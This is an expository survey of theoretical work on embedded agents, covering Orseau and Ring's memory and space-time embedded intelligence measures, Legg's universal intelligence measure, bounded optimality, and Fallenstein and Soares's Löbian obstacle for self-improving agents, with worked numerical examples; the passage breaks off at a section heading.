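Alexander's *Private memory confers no advantage* shows that an agent that correctly remembers all its actions and observations gains nothing from additional notes that the environment can't see. For every agent with such notes, there is one without them that produces every possible history with the same probability. This result doesn't hold when the record the agent shares with the environment is unreliable, because a private note of the time can then raise the agent's reward from zero to the maximum. Alexander points out that a human brain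 doesn't really provide private memory, because it is part of the world and others could observe or modify it.

Random behaviour also makes forgeries harder to detect. An agent that chooses at random can't check its remembered actions by rerunning its policy, because the policy may give different actions each time. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its history. An agent that is only slightly random could still use much of this test. A remembered action that its policy never allows would prove a forgery, and a long series of very unlikely actions would be suspicious. If the environment could also rewrite the agent's code, the test would fail completely, because an earlier program might have chosen differently.

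### What an agent should believe about its own memory

Orseau and Ring next considered an agent that knows the environment writes its memory. The agent doesn't know what it has done or seen, or how many steps have passed. One could still define its best policy from the outside, by averaging the results of each policy over all environments from the first step. They gave a formula for this but found it uninformative, because an agent that finds itself with memory *m* also needs to know how likely each environment was to produce *m*.

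An agent whose memory the environment can rewrite runs into an infinite regress when it tries to choose an action. It has to predict what it will do at the next step, when it has a new memory. At that step it won't remember its present memory, so it will have to consider every earlier memory that could have led there and what it would have done in each case. Working that out requires the same kind of calculation again. AIXI avoids the regress because it knows its past and only has to calculate forwards.

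The absentminded driver faces a small version of this problem. Suppose he plans to continue at every exit. When he reaches one, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 on average and continuing only 1. But if he always exits, he can't have passed an exit, so he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

The memory paper stops the regress by treating every possible sequence of past actions as equally likely. The probability of finding memory *m* is then

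ρ*(m) = Σ_q ρ(q) · Σₜ (γₜ/Γ) · fₜ(q, m)

Here ρ(q) is the prior weight of the environment *q*, γₜ is a weight for step *t*, and Γ is the sum of the step weights. fₜ(q, m) is the fraction of all action sequences of length *t* after which *q* writes *m*. ρ*(m) is therefore the probability that the memory will be *m* if one picks an environment according to its simplicity, a time according to the step weights, and the past actions uniformly at random. Later steps need lower weights because infinitely many steps can't all be equally probable.

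Suppose an agent with two actions finds a random string of 100 bits in its memory. One explanation is a "copycat" environment, which copies the agent's past actions into its memory. Another is a "static" environment, which writes the same string at every step whatever the agent does. Assume the copycat program is 10 bits long and the static program needs 10 bits plus the 100 bits of the string, since a random string can't be compressed.

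| | Copycat | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of the program | 2^(−10) | 2^(−110) |
| Fraction of action sequences that produce the string | 2^(−100) | 1 |
| Share of the step weights at which the string appears | γ₁₀₀/Γ | 1 |
| Contribution to ρ*(m) | 2^(−110) · γ₁₀₀/Γ | 2^(−110) |

Both explanations have to account for 100 random bits. The static environment needs a longer program to encode them, while the copycat explanation requires the agent to have taken exactly the right 100 actions. Their relative probability depends heavily on the step weights, which Orseau and Ring admit could be chosen differently. If each step has 1% less weight than the one before, γ₁₀₀/Γ is about 0.0037, and the static environment is about 270 times as probable. If each step has half the weight of the one before, it is 2^100 times as probable. Orseau and Ring suggest weights of 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is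 the length of the shortest program that outputs the number *t*, as the closest possible approach to equal weighting.

If the string is 100 ones instead, the static program can be much shorter, but the copycat's contribution stays the same because the agent treats its past actions as coin tosses. An agent that always takes action 1 would be wrong to do this, because it would be ignoring what it knows about its own habits. In the copycat world, it would be certain to find ones in its memory.

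This can lead to bad decisions, as the driver's example shows. If he follows the best plan and continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. Piccione and Rubinstein would therefore have him assign 60% probability to being at the first exit. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) examines an equilibrium concept he can use to decide whether to keep to the plan. He asks whether changing his action once would help, assuming that he follows the plan everywhere else. The next table compares his belief with the one he would have if he treated his past choice as a coin toss, leaving the step weights aside.

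| Belief that this is the first exit | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, from his actual plan | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 67%, from a coin toss | 1.33 | 1.67 |

He has no reason to abandon the plan if he holds the first belief, but he would rather continue if he holds the second. If he reasons this way at every exit, he will end up at the motel with 1 instead of an average of 4/3.

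The equilibrium approach also breaks the regress, because it takes a complete plan as given and only checks whether the agent would want to depart from it. The best plan always passes this check, but worse ones may too. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. When Tewolde and colleagues ran tests on 61 problems in 2026, a commercial program designed to find the best plan worked only on tiny examples, so they searched for equilibria instead. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power would not have this difficulty, but it would still need a prior over environments, and Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no single correct way to assign probabilities to memories.

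### The environment as a useful memory

Storing information in the environment can also help an agent. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, an early example from reinforcement learning, the environment contains explicit memory states that the agent can change through its actions. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that get a similar benefit from ordinary observations.

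An artifact here is an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded corner in her book knows that she has seen that page before, when it was unfolded. If a history contains an artifact, one can provably remove at least one other observation from it without losing any information about what comes next.

In the experiments, agents learned to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid. The agents kept no record of their past and acted only on what they could currently see, so the researchers measured memory by the number of adjustable weights in each agent. An agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path to the goal earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. This isn't very strong evidence of external memory, since a marked path also shows the agent where to go. Random paths and landmarks sometimes helped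 too, which is harder to explain that way. In the most relevant experiment, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. Rewards rose for almost every agent size, but the saving in memory was statistically significant for only one.

The definition of an artifact assumes the trace is completely reliable. If something else in the environment could fold the corner of a page the reader had never seen, the fold would no longer be an artifact. Martin, Mince and colleagues leave open what one could prove about traces that give only partial information. In the environments that Orseau and Ring consider, the agent's entire memory may consist of such traces.

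## Agents computed by their environment: the space-time embedded measure

The two 2011 papers and the memory paper exposed the agent's code, inputs and memory to the environment, but something outside the environment always ran the agent. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring let the environment run it. Their measure of intelligence is a formula that scores every possible starting program. Orseau explained the idea to Muehlhauser as taking a realistic environment and a block of memory on some computer or robot in it, then asking which initial setting of the bits leads to the highest expected utility.

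The formula grew out of two older definitions, Legg's measure and bounded optimality. The table shows which idealisation each step removes.

| Definition | What it removes | What runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | Nothing (the starting point) | Unlimited computation outside the environment |
| Bounded optimality | Free computation | A fixed machine outside the environment |
| Self-modifying, resource-bounded agent | The fixed program | An outside machine with limited time and memory |
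| Space-embedded agent | The protected code and memory, and the separate channel for actions and observations | An oracle |
| Space-time embedded agent | The outside computer | The environment |

### Legg's measure

AIXI's equations tell an agent what to do. Shane Legg turned them round so that they score an agent somebody else has built. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

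Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

Here π (pi) is the agent, ν (nu) is a possible environment, and V(π, ν) is the total reward the agent can expect there, with total reward capped at 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight, as they do in AIXI's prior.

Suppose only two environments existed, one with a 4-bit description and one with a 10-bit description. A specialist that gets a reward of 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simple one scores 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A generalist that gets 0.5 in both scores about 0.032. Legg and Hutter use this reasoning to argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is less intelligent than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

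The measure rewards sensible choices rather than lucky ones. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots a player who says it. By then an intelligent agent has learned to say "Yes", so it dies, while a very dull one might say "No" and survive. In this model, the shot can only end the rewards and can't alter the agent's program, because the program isn't in the environment.

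*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that AIXI gets the highest possible score. Nobody can apply the measure directly to a real system, however, because no program can compute K. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the preference for simple ones.

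### Bounded optimality

Legg's measure ignores how long an agent takes to decide, but an older definition takes this into account. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian objected to theories that first specify the best action and leave how to compute it for later. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules.

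They proposed choosing the best program instead of the best action. Given a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax_l V(l, M, E)

where "argmax" means the option with the highest value, and *l* ranges over all programs that M can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters under tournament conditions, and that program is bounded-optimal. The definition never demands the impossible, since it compares only programs that the machine can actually run.

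Russell and Subramanian's worked example is a machine that must route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If a new letter arrives every six seconds, the best program uses the second method. On a machine twice as fast, it uses the third, which now takes 3.5 seconds. The best program depends on the hardware, but the hardware is still separate from the environment. Russell and Subramanian also place the utility function outside both the agent and its environment, because it defines the designer's problem.

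### A self-modifying agent with limited resources

Orseau and Ring merged the two definitions. Their agent has a fixed number of computing steps per interaction and a fixed-size memory that holds both its code and its data. In each interaction, it reads the last observation and outputs an action and its next program. If it runs out of time, default values replace both outputs. The next program could be the current one with the latest observation added, so the agent can remember something by writing it into its code.

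The value of having program πₜ after the history *h* is

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) · Σ ρ(o′ | ha) · [γₜ · u(hao′) + V(πₜ₊₁, hao′)]

Here *o* is the last observation and *o′* is the next one. Programs may act at random, so the first factor is the probability that the program outputs the action *a* and the successor πₜ₊₁. The second factor is the probability of the next observation. The weight of step *t* is γₜ, and these weights add up to 1.

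AIXI's recursion contains a "max" at every step because the agent chooses the best action each time. This recursion contains none. A program does whatever it does, good or bad, and the formula adds up the consequences. The only maximisation comes at the beginning, over all the programs that could start the process:

π* = argmax V(π₁)

The best starting program is computable and stays within the limits on time and memory, but no program can find it in general. The agent from the first 2011 paper needed an oracle to consider a possible successor. The space-time embedded agent may consider its successors badly or not at all, which will lower its score.

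The formula scores every program once, from the starting point, so the weights also stay fixed. An agent with a moving horizon may have a reason to restrict its own future choices, as the reinforcement-learning agent did earlier. No such conflict between present and future choices can arise in the scoring, though the winning program may still contain one.

### The space-embedded agent

The merged agent's code and memory are still safe from interference. In the next definition they are part of the environment, which determines their contents. At each step the agent proposes its own next contents, π′. The environment receives this proposal and places π⁺ in the agent's memory, which may be the proposal, an altered version or something unrelated.

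Actions and observations then no longer need a channel of their own. If the agent wants to move an arm, it can write the command into its memory, where the environment will find it. If the environment has something to show the agent, it can write that there too. The history becomes a record of what the agent's memory has contained, and the value of a history *h* that ends with the contents πₜ is

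V(h) = Σ πₜ(π′) · Σ ρ(π⁺ | hπ′) · [γₜ · u(hπ′π⁺) + V(hπ′π⁺)]

The factor πₜ(π′) is the probability that the present contents, run as a program, write π′. An oracle still runs this program, and Orseau and Ring drop the limits on time and memory at this stage, which restores the unlimited computation that Russell and Subramanian had excluded.

A space-time embedded agent can make predictions about its own code and memory. For example, it might expect people to install new sensors and update its program to use them. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI and the Gödel machine can't predict this even in principle. They allow a partial exception for the Gödel machine, which could adopt code that outsiders propose if it can check a proof that the new code is better.

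### The final equation

The last step replaces a single factor. Instead of the oracle's πₜ(π′), the formula uses ρ(π′ | h), the probability that the environment itself turns the present contents into π′. Both factors now describe the environment, so they combine into one probability, and the two half-steps become one:

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

π* = argmax V(π₁), for programs π₁ of at most *l* bits

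In this equation, π is whatever the agent's memory contains next, and γ is the weight of that step. There is no longer a separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. An agent on a slow machine may be able to improve the machine as well as its program.

The length limit must stay because the best starting program might be infinitely long when nothing is yet known about the environment. Orseau and Ring interpret *l* as the number of bits programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent may grow later if the environment allows it. Bill Hibbard adds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the limit would be unnecessary in a finite environment.

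### The tape and the heart

Orseau and Ring picture such an agent in two ways. In one, the environment is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent is one of these tapes. The machine uses it like its other working tapes, without a special interface, and any additional agent would be another tape.

The other example is the Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are either live or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a square of cells, and we choose it by choosing which of those cells are live at the start. If *l* is 100, the square measures 10 by 10 and there are 2^100 possible agents. The cells around the square may be in any state.

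Orseau and Ring give this agent a "heart", a pattern in some critical part of the square. Utility is 1 while the pattern survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter the square and destroy the heart. A good starting square might therefore contain machinery that detects gliders and either blocks them or moves the heart out of their way.

This differs from the survival agent of 2011, which had survival as its own goal and planned how to achieve it. Here, somebody outside compares squares by the heart's survival, and nothing in the square has to represent the utility function. The winning square may just be built in a way that lasts.

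This measure rewards intelligence only when the environment is dangerous. A block of four live cells never changes unless something hits it. If that block is the heart and nothing else on the grid is alive, it survives forever and gets the maximum score of 1, so adding machinery to detect gliders could not improve the score.

The boundary between agent and environment also fades quickly. The starting square is a definite set of cells, but after a few steps its patterns mix with their surroundings, and the heart may drift away. Orseau and Ring therefore describe the later π's as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates. The window can be the whole grid, so a utility function could, for example, reward the number of live cells anywhere.

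### What stays outside

The environment now stores, alters and runs the agent, but five things in the definition are outside the environment: the prior ρ, the utility function, the horizon weights, the length limit, and whoever picks the best program.

A simple example shows how much depends on them. Suppose two programs, A and B, are short enough to qualify, and utility is 1 for every step at which the program's heart is intact. A survives each step with probability 0.9. B survives the first step with probability only 0.6, perhaps because it takes time to build its defences, and each later step with probability 0.99.

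Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, rewrites the recursion as a single expected sum, which makes the calculation easy. A program's score is the sum over all steps of each step's weight times the probability that the heart is still intact at that step.

Let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Once A has survived a step, its prospects are the same as before but count half as much. Its score V therefore satisfies V = 0.9 · (1/2 + V/2), which gives 0.82. By the same reasoning, B would score 0.98 if it started from the second step, so its overall score is 0.6 · (1/2 + 0.98/2) = 0.59. The table adds two other sets of weights.

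| Weight of step *k* | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2^k | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 · 0.99^(k−1) | 0.08 | 0.30 |

A is more intelligent by the first two standards and B by the third, although the programs and the world are the same in all three cases. From the sixth step on, B is more likely than A to be alive, so B scores higher if later steps carry enough weight. When the weights shrink by a constant percentage, B scores higher if they shrink by less than about 14.5% per step, and A scores higher if they shrink faster.

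Orseau and Ring's equation scores a starting square in the Game of Life by counting the steps its heart survives, with each step weighted. With the weights in the first row, A scores higher than B, although A's heart survives for 9 steps on average and B's for 60. The equation therefore doesn't quite imply their claim that the best starting square is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average.

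Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this kind of dependence, arguing in *Universal Intelligence* that a definition of intelligence shouldn't vary with a free parameter and that any limited horizon is too short for some task. They considered weights proportional to 1/k², but instead dropped the weights and required that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own preference for early or late rewards, which makes that preference part of the prior. Orseau and Ring can't do the same as long as the designer supplies their utility function, because their environments don't give rewards.

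The other outside choices can also reverse the result. If the prior gave B a 0.85 chance of surviving its first step, B would score 0.84 with the halving weights and beat A. If utility were 1 when the heart was gone, B would beat A by 0.41 to 0.18. If B were longer than *l* bits, it wouldn't be a candidate.

Orseau and Ring acknowledge the last of the five. Since the environment computes the agent's choices from the agent's initial bits, they say that only the processes that set those bits, such as programmers, make a "genuine choice". But programmers are also part of the environment, so Orseau and Ring conclude that the agent ultimately comes from the environment's initial conditions. This raises the question of which environments are most likely to produce a given agent, which they leave unanswered.

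### Why no reinforcement learner can be best everywhere

In the dualist setting, theorists hoped for one agent that would do well in every environment where a general agent could. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes AIXI as such an agent. Later work on exploration cast doubt on that description, but some other uncomputable agents eventually perform optimally in every computable dualist environment.

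Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any reinforcement-learning agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment only has to compare the code it starts with to a stored copy of that agent's code.

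A similar trick works against many dualist agents. If an agent is computable and never acts at random, an environment can run a copy of its program on the same history and give a reward of 1 only for actions that differ from the copy's. The agent gets no reward, while an agent that always does the opposite gets 1 every time. The trick fails against AIXI, because no program can compute its actions, and at least partly fails against an agent that acts at random. Neither uncomputability nor randomness protects an agent from an environment that reads its code, because even AIXI's code is a finite text.

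The environment in this argument doesn't penalize a lack of ability, since the agent would have received the maximum reward if its designer had added a meaningless comment to its code. But the argument doesn't depend on how the code is written. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do, but not to how its code is written. Such an environment could test the agent on one more imaginary history at each step, and give no reward until an answer differed from that of the agent it is designed to penalize. Every agent that behaves differently on some history would eventually be detected and receive a reward of 1 from then on. The conclusion therefore still holds, at least for computable agents.

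Alexander and colleagues extend Legg's measure to environments that can simulate the agent, and prove that two agents can get different scores even if they would behave identically in every ordinary environment. For example, one agent always takes action *a*. The other takes *b* if its last action was *b* and otherwise takes *a*, so in practice it never takes *b*. An environment can simulate what the agent would do after taking *b*, and reward only the first agent. Legg's original measure always gives the two agents the same score.

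In one of their test environments, a button appears on a quarter of the turns. The agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for ignoring it. On the other turns, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed a button and earns 1 otherwise. Always pushing therefore yields an average of −0.5 per turn, and never pushing yields +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps, because they could account for the reward from each push but not for the losses that their readiness to push caused on the other turns.

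The embedded measure can still have a highest score. An environment that punishes one particular agent has to contain a description of that agent, so if the agent is complicated, the environment is too, and a prior that favours simplicity gives it almost no weight. An environment that punishes a whole class of programs, such as all those with an even number of bits, is much simpler and matters more. The argument rules out an agent that scores highest under every prior, so the measure still depends on ρ.

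### Does the framework avoid self-reference?

An embedded agent uses its environment to think, so its thinking changes the environment it is thinking about. If it tries to calculate all the consequences of its actions, it has to include the consequences of the calculation. Orseau and Ring write that their framework avoids this issue entirely. The framework assigns each program a value, given what the environment would allow the program to compute, and selects the program with the highest value. That program may or may not reason about itself, depending on which leads to a higher value in that environment.

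This is correct as a claim about the definition. The scores of 0.82 and 0.59 in the toy case didn't require A or B to know anything about itself. The definition also avoids a mismatch that affects AIXI. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so if its environment contains another AIXI, the true environment isn't among its hypotheses. A space-time embedded agent can't be more powerful than its environment, because the environment computes it.

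The definition avoids self-reference by keeping the evaluator outside the environment. If the evaluator is a programmer who lives in the environment, a complete ρ describes the programmer too, and the choice of π₁ becomes evidence about the world. Suppose half of all possible worlds are dangerous, and programmers install cautious code in 90% of the dangerous worlds and 10% of the safe ones, and bold code in the rest.

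| | Chance of surviving in a dangerous world | Chance of surviving in a safe world | Chance of surviving, given that somebody installed this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious code | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Bold code | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Cautious code is better in both kinds of world, but bold code scores higher in the last column because it is mostly found in worlds with little danger. That column shows the result of reading ρ(π₂ | π₁) as an ordinary conditional probability. To get the right answer, the evaluator has to treat the choice of code as coming from outside the world and carrying no information about it. This is the dualist assumption again, applied to the agent's maker instead of the agent.

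The framework also doesn't solve the hard part, which is writing the program. Nobody can score 2^100 candidate programs, so designers will have to write code that makes good decisions about itself and its successors for reasons the designers can understand. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) took up that problem within this framework in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

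Hibbard's alternative lets the agent reason about itself, but only approximately. His self-modelling agent calculates from its history how much utility followed each past action. It then learns a model that predicts these values and picks the action with the highest predicted value. If adding memory has usually led to better results, the agent will expect more memory to help again, without simulating the more powerful agent it would become. Hibbard sees no circularity in this, because an agent with limited resources and a limited history learns only a rough model of itself. He has no proof that such an agent will keep following its designers' intentions.

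### Too general, too hard

Hibbard calls the framework elegant and says it assumes so little that it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent might change. He thinks the same lack of assumptions makes it fail as a basis for a solution. AIXI can update its prior because its observations rule out programs. The embedded definition doesn't specify which part of the agent's contents is an observation, so it includes no procedure for working out ρ. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be convincing as a theory of intelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI also criticised how the measure handles the prior.

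Orseau answered an early form of the objection in a 2013 conversation with Muehlhauser. Some people worried that a framework about arbitrary blocks of bits loses the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He replied that the traditional framework doesn't capture this essence either, because a stone fits it as an agent that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same thing. He also said that real agents, such as an AI system spread over many machines, have no neat boundaries.

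The two measures still differ, though the reply about stones is fair. In Legg's measure, a stone does well in the few environments that reward doing nothing and badly in most others, so its average is low. The embedded measure works the same way if ρ covers many possible worlds. Orseau and Ring recommend such a ρ, and suggest biasing it with everything people know about the real world. They also accept an accurate model of a single world as ρ, though they think it unrealistic to expect one. The score then measures only how well a program suits that world, and a stone gets the highest score if the world is quiet.

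Inputs and outputs can also be recovered from the more general picture. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) place an agent in an environment like the Game of Life, which can carry out any computation and applies the same local rule to every cell. Some cells hold the agent's internal state, and others serve as its inputs and outputs. They prove that if the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect the internal state over a certain number of steps, the arrangement is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, acting in an environment it can only partly see. The traditional framework is therefore a special case, and the theorem gives a condition for using it. When the condition holds, anything that damages the agent must come in through its inputs. The condition fails if, for example, a glider strikes the internal state without passing through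 the input cells.

Orseau responded to the complaint that the framework is too difficult to use by saying that the goal had been a framework closer to the real world, not one with easy theorems and algorithms. If it was hard to work with, he said, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He thought it was still useful as a reminder of what textbook models leave out, and that it mattered for general AI but probably not for applied machine learning.

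The difficulty of the world explains only part of the difficulty of the framework. Russell and Subramanian also started from a realistic constraint, but they restricted themselves to simple machines and tasks, so they could prove which program was best for a mail sorter. Orseau and Ring prove nothing comparable about their final equation. They concede that for narrow AI the equation may be a step backwards from Russell's definition, because it hides the loop of actions and observations that one would want to reason about. They also write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ is the universe we live in. They do know that it allows intelligent patterns to last for a long time, partly because skulls protect them.

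Others' work building on the equation has so far also been very abstract. Leuenberger uses it to address puzzles about mind-uploading and teleportation. He lets π stand for the complete state of a brain and its utility for pleasure minus suffering. He then derives a rule that a mind should care more about other minds the shorter their descriptions can be, given its own state. He says useful approximations of his formulas would need a new line of research.

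Lewandowski and colleagues came closer to practice. They replaced the outside utility function with a quantity they call interactivity, which is the complexity of an agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. An agent scores highly if its behaviour stays complex but can be predicted from its past. They proved that an agent's finite size limits its score, and that under a computable approximation an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, neural networks built only from linear layers sustained high scores, and larger ones did better, while the scores of standard nonlinear networks collapsed. These agents observed only their own actions, so the experiments tested continual learning without an environment that could read, damage or run the agent.

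## Agents that must trust their own successors

Orseau and Ring's measure ranks starting programs from outside the environment. Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent within the environment can justify installing its own next version. Orseau and Ring had written that finding the best starting program is exactly what builders of general AI are trying to do. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving AI system has the same goal whenever it chooses its next version.

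AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its formula assumes that its later versions will also maximise expected utility. An embedded agent's later versions are part of its environment, so it has to convince itself that they will behave well. But this also lets it consider a radical change, such as spreading itself over many computers, in the same way as it considers staying the same.

### A suggester and a verifier

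Fallenstein and Soares simplified Orseau and Ring's model to a single decision. The agent makes one observation, *o*, and takes one action, *a*. The action includes the state in which the agent leaves itself, so installing new code and keeping the old code are both ordinary actions. The action's expected utility, EU(o, a), is between 0 and 1, and its definition contains everything the agent assumes about its environment. The agent needs only the definition and never has to calculate the value.

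The agent chooses its action in three steps:

1. A fallback policy, *f*, supplies a default action, f(o).
2. A suggester looks for something better. It returns either an error or an action *a* with a formal proof that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
3. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action *a*. Otherwise it takes f(o).

The proof must follow from the axioms of a fixed theory, *T*. This could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough to derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. Checking a proof is mechanical, so nobody has to trust the suggester. The agent will do at least as well as its fallback policy as long as *T* is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true.

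Fallenstein and Soares relate this to Ben Goertzel's aim of building an AI system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A fallback policy of doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world, and any benefit has to come from the suggester. But the guarantee depends on how EU is defined. If the definition leaves out something people care about, the verifier will accept actions that damage it.

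They concede that formal proof is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world. They chose it because it suits reasoning about source code, and because they expected similar difficulties in systems that don't use proofs.

### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose the suggester proposes installing a new version of the agent with a better suggester. The new version has its own fallback policy, f′, and its verifier accepts proofs in a theory T′. The present agent will approve the change if it can prove three things.

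The first is an equation for the value of installing it:

EU(o, a) = P* · U* + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

P* is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the new version's code no longer determines what happens, and U* is the expected utility in that case. Otherwise the new version makes an observation o′ and takes the action π′(o′), whose expected utility is EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

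The agent must also prove that this sum would be at least EU(o, f(o)) if the new version always used its fallback policy, and that the new version never does worse than its fallback policy.

For example, suppose the old default action is worth 0.5. The boundary has a 10% chance of breaking down, which would leave a utility of 0.2. Otherwise, the agent receives one of two observations, each with a 45% chance overall, and the new fallback policy is worth 0.6 after one and 0.5 after the other. The expected utility with the fallback policy is 0.02 + 0.27 + 0.225 = 0.515. If the new version never does worse than its fallback policy, installing it is worth at least 0.515, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should approve.

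Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove the two claims about the environment. This is a large assumption, because P* and U* have to cover every threat that Orseau and Ring's mortal agents faced, including damage and hostile rewriting.

The paper is about the remaining claim, that the new version never does worse than its fallback policy. By inspecting the new version's code, the agent can prove that after any observation the new version will either take its fallback action or have a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good. The agent still needs to know that whatever T′ proves about these actions is true. It can't check the proofs, because the new version will find them only later and may be better at finding them, so it has to trust them all in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the similar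 point that it is harder to affirm every judgement another agent might make than to approve its judgement about one particular action.

The designers relied on the soundness of *T* when they built the first agent. That agent must now make the same argument about its successor and prove it within *T*.

### Löb's theorem

If the new version uses the same theory, so that *T*′ = *T*, the agent must prove in *T* that if *T* proves a statement, the statement is true. For the statement "0 = 1", this amounts to proving that *T* is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A theory that proves that all its own theorems are true is therefore inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything.

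Löb's theorem, from 1955, sharpens this result by covering any single statement *S*. If *T* proves "if *S* is provable in *T*, then *S* is true", then *T* already proves *S*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself except on statements it can already prove.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* is provable in *T*, then *S* is true." Assume that *T* proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true".

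1. If *L* is provable, then *T* also proves that *L* is provable. Together with *L* itself, this gives a proof of *S*. *T* can formalise this reasoning, so it proves "if *L* is provable, then *S* is provable".
2. Combined with the assumption, this gives "if *L* is provable, then *S* is true".
3. That sentence is *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. *T* therefore also proves that *L* is provable, and *S* follows.

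The argument holds whether or not *S* is true. In the agent's case, *S* is the statement that every possible action is at least as good as the new version's fallback action. If *T* proved that its own proofs about these comparisons were sound, it would prove all of the comparisons, and the fallback policy would provably be the worst of all policies. The new version's verifier could then approve any action.

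### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate too much self-trust with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, at any time. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

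In the formal version, the fallback action is to press, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. That choice will be either to press or to wait because of a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. If the agent trusts the proof, it can conclude that waiting is worth at least 1 in both cases, so the verifier approves waiting even though its actual value is 0.

The informal argument requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. Because it doesn't depend on proofs or Löb's theorem, Fallenstein and Soares expect the problem to be general. They point to a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs to get around Löb's theorem. That system turned out to have almost the same paradox.

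The argument depends on a goal without a deadline, which Orseau and Ring's measure can't quite express. Their weights on future steps add up to a finite number, so pressing the button in the very distant future must be worth almost as little as never pressing it. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1%, the agent's argument would show only that waiting is worth 99% as much as pressing now. This removes the informal paradox. The formal problem remains because a theory that proves all its own theorems are true is still inconsistent, and a suggester that found the contradiction could use it to prove that waiting is better.

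### The Löbian obstacle

If both versions use ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, the agent can't prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy. So it can't use this argument to approve the new version, even if the only change is a faster search for proofs that the same verifier checks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

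The Löbian obstacle helps in the button example because an agent that uses ZFC can't justify waiting, so it takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

An agent could still approve a successor that follows a fixed table of actions, if the agent can prove directly that each entry is good enough. The obstacle arises when the successor will make its own decisions by finding new proofs, as any useful self-improving system of this design would.

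### Partial solutions

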